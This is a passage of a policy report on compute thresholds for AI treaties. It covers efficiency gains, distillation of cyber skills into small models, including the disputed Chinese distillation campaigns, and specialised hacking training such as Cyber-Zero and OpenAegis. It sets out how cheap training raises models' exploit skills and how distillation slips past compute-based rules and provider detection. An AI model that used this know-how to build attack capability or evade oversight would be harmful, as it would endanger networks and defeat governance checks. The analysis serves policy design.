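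Some published figures don't belong in this comparison. The price of using a model at a fixed level of capability has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this partly reflects cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and the use of small distilled models. Developers' own estimates can also count a gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, suggests that part of this may come from engineers' work to keep larger clusters of chips busy. That work lets a developer perform more operations, so the growth of training compute already includes it.

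### Gains that grow with scale

The discussion so far has assumed that the efficiency gain is the same for training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods. They mainly compared two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM, which was standard for language models until about 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced it, relates the tokens in a passage to each other directly.

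To reach the same loss as the Transformer, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Between those points, the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. On a graph of loss against compute, the Transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's as well as further to the left.

Most other improvements were small and hardly depended on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements from a modern Transformer together, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Multiplying their separately measured effects would have predicted 3.43 times as much.

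They found one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made large models too big for the amount of data they trained on. Correcting this balance barely reduces the compute needed at 10^20 FLOP but reduces it nearly tenfold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the paper treats as the frontier in 2025. At that scale, all the improvements together give an estimated 21,400-fold gain in efficiency over an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer and the better balance of data account for 91% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

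This estimate relies on a very large extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends about six orders of magnitude beyond them. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP now in law are two or three orders of magnitude higher still. Over such a range, small changes in slope greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with a revised central estimate of 3,360-fold. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because other researchers have also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

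If the gains grow with scale, small developers have benefited much less from algorithmic progress than the usual figures suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the same results to estimate that, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold (1.9-fold a year) instead of 21,400-fold (3.5-fold a year). Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from switching to the Transformer, so that part isn't available to developers who already use it.

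*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes nanochat, a hobby-scale project that matches GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. The essay attributes about sixfold to cheaper hardware and 2.5-fold to better use of the chips, which leaves 40-fold from algorithms and data, or about 1.7-fold a year. This breakdown is a guess by someone who has never trained a language model, but the resulting rate is close to the 1.57-fold in the September experiment.

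Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would remain more effective than its supporters expect. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on algorithms partly on the assumption that efficiency triples every year, and that restriction is less necessary if most of the gain came from larger training runs. This is a fair point about past gains, but a cap would also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit on compute, they might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The best-funded researchers have spent years on methods for large runs, so past progress at 10^18 FLOP may understate what they could achieve at that scale if they tried.

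The switch from LSTMs also can't explain the fast rates that Scher found, because language models had already moved to Transformers by 2023. Better data, including synthetic data and distillation, probably explains more of those rates. The September experiment didn't test synthetic data, distillation or post-training.

The low estimates therefore apply to someone who pre-trains a small model on public text. A threshold also has to cover a capable follower who uses every available shortcut, so tenfold a year is a better planning figure than threefold. The tenfold figure is still likely to be wrong, quite possibly several times too high or too low.

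### Who gets a capability first, and who gets it later

Higher efficiency helps large and small developers in different ways. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model that combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested, f_h converts it into training compute, and f_a converts the compute into performance p. Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less and more people can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which the paper calls the performance effect.

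Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can reach a certain capability. As efficiency rises, the large developer reaches it first, then the company and finally the individual. By then, the large developer has reached a better capability. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting security vulnerabilities, to spread in the same order.

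How soon a small criminal group could afford to train a model able to attack a network unaided depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic improvement. Suppose that training such a model now costs $500 million, about what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training a model with the same capability will cost about $5.5 million after three years, which is still a serious investment for a company. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it will cost about $150,000, which a small criminal group could afford.

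*The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency. It argues that governments would have to lower the threshold as dangerous models came to need less compute, and that the training would eventually move to clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer chip were ever enough, control through compute would probably become infeasible.

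The largest developers have increased their spending much faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. Scale dependence widens it too, because a steeper curve gives large developers a big performance effect but gives small ones only a weak access effect. But if a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief copies them, others get the capability at once without paying for training. A threshold based on training cost doesn't restrict either route once the model exists.

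Pilz and colleagues see the time between the first dangerous model and later models that match it as a chance to prepare defences. The leading developers could use their better models to find vulnerabilities before others exploit them. This suits cyber security better than many other fields, because a software patch can protect every machine that installs it. It does little for organisations that install patches late, as WannaCry showed. Against them, an attacker may need only a capability two or three years behind the frontier, and further progress by the leaders doesn't make that capability less dangerous.

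### Whether cyber skills follow the general rate

Nobody appears to have measured how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of hacking skill is falling. All the estimates above use loss on ordinary text or scores on general benchmarks, and there are good reasons to doubt that one rate fits every field. The September experiment's write-up says that coding tests would probably have given very different numbers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the overall and mathematics capability indexes, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of it in software engineering.

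The compute needed for cyber skills could fall faster than average as training on checkable tasks improves, because exploits are well suited to that kind of training. But a model learns little from practice if it never succeeds. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks probably works poorly or not at all below a certain scale, though it calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. If that is right, small models may soon get much better at short exploits but remain unable to carry out long attacks.

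The trend in cyber time horizons doesn't settle the matter. If the horizon rises as effective compute to the power γ, its growth of 4.3-fold a year and the fivefold growth in training compute imply a yearly efficiency gain g of:

g = 4.3^(1/γ) / 5

With γ at 0.5, the gain is 3.7-fold a year. With γ at 0.35, it is 13-fold. Both values are plausible.

Evaluators could measure the catch-up rate directly by repeating Scher's method with a cyber test. They would pick a fixed level, such as a one-hour time horizon, and find the model that reached it with the least compute, including post-training, in each half-year since 2024. Open-weight models would be enough for the lower levels. But for the level that matters most to a treaty, the ability to run a whole attack unaided, evaluators would need compute figures that the leading developers don't publish.

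## Accounting for distillation into smaller models

Some of the fastest catch-up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can gain skills that its own training compute would never have produced alone, so a threshold that counts only that compute may miss it. Counting the teacher's compute as well fixes this but causes other problems.

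### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, the developer has full access to the teacher. Both models read the same text, and at each point the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. After "the web server listens on port", it might give 443 a probability of 60%, 80 a probability of 25% and 8080 a probability of 10%. The student makes its own prediction, and the computer adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the gap between the two, usually measured as:

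D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when their probabilities are identical. Ordinary pre-training shows a model only the port number that the writer used. The teacher's probabilities also show which other answers were reasonable, so the student learns more from each token.

In the second form, the student learns to predict text that the teacher generated. The developer sends the teacher many tasks, collects its worked solutions, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. For a model that uses tools, each example is a trajectory, a record of the teacher's commands and the output of each. The developer needs only the text that any paying customer receives, not the teacher's parameters or probabilities.

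A small model learns a skill with less compute from a teacher model's worked solutions than from raw text, because very little of the web shows anyone doing the task from start to finish. Worked solutions also spare it much trial and error. A small model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts must make about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from, while a teacher that solves it half the time needs about two. If the small model never succeeds, using a teacher may be the only practical way to get started.

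### What students have gained

The classic example is DistilBERT, a 2019 model distilled from Google's BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a 30- to 40-fold reduction in training compute for anyone who already has BERT. Someone without BERT would have needed 103% of its training compute to produce both models.

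A small model can improve much more when trained on a larger model's full reasoning than on final answers alone, though the benefit varies by task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 0.8% before this training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers. Training on full reasoning from small commercial models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI raised its score to between 52% and 55%. The low starting score suggests that part of the gain came from learning how to set out an answer. On the harder MATH problems, the model scored only 12% to 16% after training on the same teachers' reasoning, compared with 11% after training on final answers.

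In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of distillation for cyber skills. They planted 1,034 flaws in 80 real software projects and recorded teacher models working on them. They then trained three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on the attempts that passed an automatic check, and tested the trained models on repairing 150 real flaws.

*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter hacking model from the security company Alias Robotics, trained with on-policy distillation. In this method, the student model attempts a task and the teacher model supplies its own probabilities for what the student wrote, so the student is corrected on its own mistakes. The test consisted of 171 small steps taken from hacking competitions.

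| Student | Teacher | Task | Before | After | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4-mini | Repairing flaws | 58.0% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Itself | Repairing flaws | 58.0% | 64.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | GPT-5.4-mini | Repairing flaws | 8.7% | 16.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-5.4-mini | Repairing flaws | 6.0% | 9.3% | 74.0% |
| Alias Robotics 4B | Larger open model | Hacking steps | 7.6% | 21.1% | Not stated |

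The largest Gemma student came within two repairs of its teacher, but it was already good at the task. The 12-billion-parameter student nearly doubled its score but remained far behind the teacher. The largest student also gained 6.7 points from training on its own successful attempts, so the stronger teacher accounts for only about half of its 14.7-point gain, and the rest came from practice problems with a reliable check.

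This training took very little compute. Lbath and colleagues trained each student on a single H200 chip. Alias Robotics used about 314 chip-hours on a workstation chip. Even if that chip had run at an H100's full rated speed, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the post-training compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

### Three ways to count a student's compute

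Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A developer has a teacher model trained with 10^27 FLOP and uses it to train a student model with 10^24 FLOP. Assume that the teacher uses 1 trillion parameters on each token, and that the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 8.3 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter, the teacher uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP for each token it generates or scores.

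The simplest rule counts only the compute used to train the student, and Epoch AI notes that current policies typically do so. Under this rule, the student's compute is 1% of the threshold.

A second rule also counts the compute used to produce the teacher's outputs. Generating 100 billion tokens of solutions, including those the developer discards, adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which hardly changes the total. The teacher would have to generate about 50 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than three times the text that DeepSeek-V3 trained on. If the teacher instead supplies probabilities for all the student's training text, it adds 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore has some effect on a company that distils its own models, but almost none on a rival that buys written answers.

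A third rule adds the whole of the teacher's training.

| What the rule counts | Student's total | Compared with the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 10^24 FLOP | 1% |
| Plus writing 100 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2% |
| Plus probabilities for all training text | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 18% |
| Plus the teacher's training | 1.001 × 10^27 FLOP | 10 times |

The third rule covers the student and every other student of that teacher. If 1,000 developers each train one, they and the teacher's developer use 2 × 10^27 FLOP in total. The rule would record 1,000 separate models of more than 10^27 FLOP each, or about 10^30 FLOP in total. One of these models might be a hacking agent, while the others sort customer emails.

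Dividing the teacher's compute among its students is worse. With 1,000 students, each student's share is 10^24 FLOP, which brings its total to 2 × 10^24, far below the threshold. A dangerous student's count would also fall whenever somebody trained another harmless student from the same teacher.

Both of the broader rules also depend on facts that the student's developer may not have. A developer who buys answers from a commercial service usually doesn't know the teacher's parameter count or training compute. The provider knows both but can't tell which customers train on the answers. Because the public web now contains so much text written by large models, a strict version of the third rule would apply to nearly every new model.

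A negotiator might prefer to multiply the student's compute by a typical saving from distillation, but nobody has a reliable figure for that saving in hacking agents. The ratio from DistilBERT, a single small model from 2019, would raise the student's count from 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^25, still under the threshold.

The omission gives companies a way to avoid European law. As Harned explains, a company could train a teacher model above 10^25 FLOP, never offer it in the European Union, and sell a student model there that falls below the threshold. The Commission can classify smaller models on other grounds, but that would help only if someone tested the student first.

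For a cap or a declaration duty, the most workable rule is to count only the student's compute. Auditors can check that total, and the parties will already have prohibited or declared the teacher. A testing trigger also has to account for the teacher. Developers could declare which teachers they used, and any student of a teacher above the threshold would be tested for cyber capability, whatever its own compute. This avoids adding together operations that did different things.

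It would cover a great many student models. Excluding those that used little teacher output would miss the cases that matter, because a few thousand good trajectories can be enough. Testing so many students is manageable if the tests are automated and cheap, and even AISI's hardest cyber range costs only a few hundred dollars a run. If the harm is $10 billion, as in the earlier illustration, a $1,000 screening test would be worthwhile even if only one student in 10 million were dangerous, provided the test worked and somebody acted on the result. The weak point is that developers would have to be honest about where their training data came from, because a chip inventory can't show this.

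### Short tasks and long attacks

Nobody appears to have tested a student model and its teacher on the same cyber range, so it is unclear whether a student can acquire its teacher's ability to carry out a whole attack. The published gains are on much shorter tasks. The Alias Robotics test allows five steps per problem and no extended reasoning. It is probably a poor guide to what a model could do with hours and a large budget, since Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 29%, behind Alias Robotics' own 30-billion-parameter model at 41%.

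The training examples are also short. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), student models learned from two open models' solutions to hacking competition problems. Most of the successful trajectories took 5 to 15 turns. The teachers solved many problems only once in 12 attempts, and successful trajectories for a long attack would be even harder to collect. The best student, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 32% after learning from both teachers and 29% or 31% after learning from only one.

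Long tasks also expose a weakness of learning from recordings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that the student learns only from situations the teacher encountered. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher wouldn't have made, it faces a situation that no example covers. If the student makes such a mistake at 2% of steps, it has only a 13% chance of getting through a 100-step attack without one.

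Recordings of a teacher recovering from its own errors would help. On-policy distillation addresses the problem directly, but it requires a teacher that can respond to whatever the student does. This is easy with an open-weight teacher. The requirement is less restrictive than it seems, because a developer who can only reach the teacher through a paid service can still have it grade the student's attempts.

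The most worrying evidence concerns Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was five months older. US agencies say that Zhipu had by then trained on billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, one of the first models to finish an AISI range. But Zhipu has its own engineers and base models, so this doesn't establish that distillation gave the model its skill. The comparison with Mythos Preview also covers only building exploits, not carrying out whole attacks.

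A student model can probably match its teacher on a narrow cyber task if it is large enough and already competent. There is too little evidence to say whether it can do so in long unaided attacks. Evaluators could test this by distilling a model that has finished The Last Ones into students of several sizes and counting how many of the 32 steps each one completes.

### The dispute over Chinese training on American models

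In 2026, distillation became a subject of dispute between governments. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

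Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to operators linked to Alibaba, though this figure and Google's are the companies' own counts.

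The skills that Anthropic lists as targets include coding, tool use and making long chains of decisions. A model needs all of these to attack a network, though none of them is itself hacking. A model distilled from a service that refuses to write exploits can therefore still gain much of the skill needed for an attack.

The US government took up the complaint in an April memo from the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). In July, he accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers replied that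 there was no evidence for this and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names six companies, says that they took billions of tokens, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, although those models were released months before either teacher. The advisory may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but it doesn't distinguish between versions.

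China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

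It is still unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, a US official calls it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies say it is one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP notes that benchmark scores can't separate these causes.

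The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be about 0.01% of V3's training text even at 10,000 tokens each, but small datasets can be useful in post-training. The Reuters investigation describes a Shanghai team that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Counting the compute used to generate the exchanges would add little, even for the largest campaigns on record. If all 44.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's two disclosures averaged 5,000 tokens from a teacher using 1 trillion parameters, generating them took about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than half a per cent of a 10^26 threshold.

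### What an agreement could ask of teachers

An agreement could require the owners of powerful models to make distillation harder, for example by verifying customers and looking for bulk collection. Anthropic recognises bulk collection by thousands of similar prompts arriving from coordinated accounts. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests. Developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as hard to stop.

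Owners could also reveal less of their models' reasoning. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learned less from summaries of its teacher's reasoning than from the full reasoning, though still a useful amount. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit conversation history, which is a way to extract reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. This is risky in cyber security, because a wrongly suspected customer might be a defender trying to fix a flaw.

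None of these measures works on an open-weight teacher, because anyone can run it privately and collect both its text and its probabilities. Lbath and colleagues used an open-weight teacher for half their student models, and Alias Robotics used one too. Action on such models is effective only before the developer publishes the parameters.

The duties would also fall unevenly. Most of the strongest teacher models are American, so the United States would gain protection for its companies while China gave up a cheap source of training data. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports. A ban limited to collecting exploits and attack trajectories might be easier to agree on, since both governments have reason to keep them from criminals. Such a ban would not cover general coding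 or tool use.

A cap on teacher models would do more than any of these. A student trained on demonstrations needs a teacher that can produce them, so if no model can run a long attack unaided, smaller models have no such attacks to copy. Students can sometimes surpass their teachers, however. The largest student in the *CyberForge* experiment slightly outscored its teacher on a second repair test, 14.8% to 13.0%, and improved even when it served as its own teacher. But students with weaker teachers would have to improve much more through their own practice to reach the same level.

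A cap adopted now would not prevent the first capable teacher models, because they already exist. MIRI's draft would leave them in use. Even if the parties shut them down, developers could keep training student models on saved outputs.

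## Accounting for specialised cyber training

A developer can also make an existing model better at hacking by training it further on security work. This training may use a teacher model's outputs, as in distillation, but it can instead use public accounts of past attacks or the model's own practice. In the published cases, it probably adds less than 1% to the compute used to train the original model, but it may double the model's cyber skill.

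### How the training works

The simpler method trains the model to imitate records of solved tasks, like the trajectories that developers use in distillation.

The other method is reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when an automatic check shows that they worked. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on its latest models, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes having the model try each task 16 times and giving each attempt a score:

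Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Rᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and R̄ is the average over all 16 attempts. If four attempts succeed, R̄ is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing, so developers often start by training the model on records of solved tasks and switch to rewards once it succeeds some of the time.

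Security suits both methods because a computer can often tell whether an attack worked. Many serious flaws involve a program reading or writing memory that it shouldn't, and a free tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when this happens and reports where. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Anthropic's researchers relied on this tool. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. There is also plenty of practice material, since OSS-Fuzz, a public project that tests open-source software, has tens of thousands of confirmed flaws.

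The check must distinguish the intended crash from others, because a large program may crash in dozens of ways. A common solution is to run the model's input on the program before and after its developers repaired the flaw, and accept the input only if it crashes the old version and not the new one. This goes wrong if the repair was incomplete or if the developers changed something else at the same time. Xiaomi instead compares the type and location of the crash with the original report of the flaw. Both methods take almost no compute.

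### Cyber-Zero and competition problems

In many hacking competitions, organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable system, and contestants prove they succeeded by submitting it. Most organisers take the systems offline soon after the competition. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train models on these problems without the systems.

The researchers collected 6,188 write-ups in which contestants explain their solutions, excluding those from the competitions that supplied their test problems. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 then simulated the contestant and another simulated the computer. The second copy, with access to the write-up, generated plausible output for each command and gave a small hint when the first got stuck. They kept only records that ended with the correct flag and passed checks on format and realism, then dropped the longest,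 leaving 9,464.

The researchers trained several open-weight models on these records. One of their tests, NYU CTF Bench, has 192 usable problems from a university-level competition. Training raised the share that Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved from 2.6% to 9.9%, or from 5 problems to 19, when the model always chose its most probable next word. With some randomness in its choices, the share rose from 2.0% to 7.7%. The table gives the average over three sets of competition problems.

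| Qwen3 model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 33.4% |

After security training, the smallest model did slightly better than the largest had done before training. If Alibaba pre-trained both on the same amount of text, the largest took four times as much compute, so the security training improved performance on these tests about as much as a fourfold increase in compute. Size still mattered after training, since the 32-billion-parameter model remained well ahead of the others.

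### OpenAegis and real software flaws

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model and real software in *CyberFactory*. They started with Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters on each token, and called the trained version OpenAegis. Its teacher was GLM 5.2, another open-weight model.

The researchers turned public reports of flaws into tasks with automatic checks, and dropped some that models could already solve. They gave the teacher a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities, with steps to inspect the code, explore possible inputs systematically, check the evidence and try again if the check failed. OpenAegis learned from the teacher's successful attempts but did not have the procedure during the test.

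The test was CyberGym, in which a model receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Each model had the same tools and an hour per task.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, the base model | 397 billion (17 billion) | 29.6% |
| GLM 5.2, the teacher | 744 billion (40 billion) | 43.3% |
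| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis | 397 billion (17 billion) | 58.1% |

OpenAegis scored nearly twice as high as its base model and also outperformed its teacher model. Much of the change was in how it approached the tasks. Across all its attempts, OpenAegis compiled programs with AddressSanitizer 1,795 times, compared with 155 for Qwen 3.5, and it was less likely to submit one guess after another.

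The true gain in skill may be smaller than 28.5 points. Yang and colleagues didn't test Qwen 3.5 with the written procedure, which might have produced some of the same habits without the specialised training. CyberGym also draws on the same public collections of flaws as the training tasks, and they don't describe removing the overlap, so some of the test problems may have appeared in OpenAegis's training.

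Reproducing a known flaw is also only part of an attack. But software companies often describe a flaw when they release a patch for it, and a model that can turn that description into a working trigger helps an attacker act before slower users install the patch.

### The extra compute

Compute for this kind of training follows from the usual formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D. For Cyber-Zero, the researchers kept only records of up to 32,768 tokens and went through them twice, so D is at most:

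9,464 × 32,768 × 2 ≈ 6.2 × 10^8 tokens

For the 14-billion-parameter model, the security training comes to 5.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 chip at 50% utilisation could do in 29 hours. Alibaba reported pre-training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which puts the base model's total at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The security training therefore added less than 0.002% to that total.

European rules would also count the compute used to write the records. This adds about 9 × 10^19 FLOP if DeepSeek-V3 made three attempts for each write-up, the attempts averaged 32,768 tokens, and both copies processed every token. The total is then 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, still 0.005% of the compute used to train the base model.

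OpenAegis is harder to estimate because Yang and colleagues don't give the number of training examples. They do say that they went through the data three times and that no example was longer than 131,072 tokens. Suppose there were 100,000 examples of that length, or 13 billion tokens. This is probably the right order of magnitude, since Xiaomi used 11 billion tokens of security records to train a 9-billion-parameter model. The extra compute would be:

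6 × (17 × 10^9) × (3 × 13.1 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP

If Qwen 3.5 had as much pre-training data as Qwen3, its pre-training took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the security training added 0.1% to that. The short formula underestimates the compute used on passages this long, but even if the security training took several times more compute than estimated, it would still add less than 1%.

Neither base model reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on these assumptions, and the security training makes no practical difference. Both exceeded the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty before they received any security training.

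Training by reward uses more compute because the model has to make many attempts. Xiaomi's larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, uses 42 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company's timeline for the reward stage covers 30 steps of up to 3.7 billion tokens each. Generating those tokens and training on them takes about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of pre-training compute. Security tasks made up 4% of the mix, so they used around 0.02% as much compute as pre-training.

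That estimate may be much too low. Xiaomi says the stage cost $2.6 million. At $2 an hour, that would rent enough H100 time for more than 2 × 10^24 operations at 50% utilisation. Chips often sit idle during this kind of training while the model's tools run, but they would have to be idle a great deal to explain a sixtyfold gap between the two figures.

Both main studies also used fairly short tasks. A developer could reward a model for completing whole attacks on a simulated network, but each attempt would take far longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, 16 attempts at each of 1,000 such networks would cost about $2.7 million, roughly as much as Xiaomi's entire reward stage. Specialised training for long attacks may therefore use enough compute to show up in a compute count, at least until models become much faster.

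### Specialised models against general ones

According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable hacking model of spring 2026, for its cyber skills. They attribute those skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

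The word "explicitly" leaves some room for doubt, because Anthropic hasn't published what tasks the model practised on, and a large collection of automatically checked coding tasks could easily include fixing or reproducing security bugs. Epoch AI found that an early version of the model was clearly weaker at cyber tasks than the released one, which suggests that later training helped but doesn't show what that training contained.

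*Cyber-Zero* reports some evidence that points the other way. The researchers tested two models that others had trained to fix ordinary software bugs. The larger one averaged 12.7% on the competition problems, while a general model of the same size from the same family averaged 23.2%. The smaller one solved nothing, apparently because it had largely stopped following instructions. Narrow coding training therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to security. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, because that account describes broad gains in a far larger model.

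Xiaomi's results allow a more direct comparison between trained and untrained skills. Xiaomi trained its models to trigger known flaws, the skill CyberGym tests. ExploitGym and ExploitBench test the harder task of building exploits. Xiaomi reported all the scores below, but did not list CyberGym scores for its American rivals.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (previous version) | 40.0 | 0.2 | 16.6 |
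| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 95.1 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 94.0 | 17.8 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 22.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 30.3 | 78.5 |

(Xiaomi corrected what it considered faults in CyberGym, so its scores can't be compared with OpenAegis's 58.1%.)

On the practised task, Flash did as well as Pro, although Pro had about 1.8 times as much pre-training compute. On the exploit tests, Pro scored two to three times as high as Flash, and the American models did better still. This fits the idea that practice that takes little compute can bring a modest model close to the ceiling on one skill, while harder skills still depend on general ability. It isn't proof, because the new MiMo models improved at nearly everything. Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 19.0 to 71.9 between versions, so training on security tasks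 can't account for all of the rise on CyberGym.

Other comparisons show a similar split between single steps and full problems. Alias Robotics' 30-billion-parameter hacking model beat Opus 5.5 on single steps from competition problems. But on the full problems in *Cyber-Zero*, the general model Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 43.3%, ten points more than the best specialised model. The models known to have finished AISI's ranges are also general-purpose ones from leading developers.

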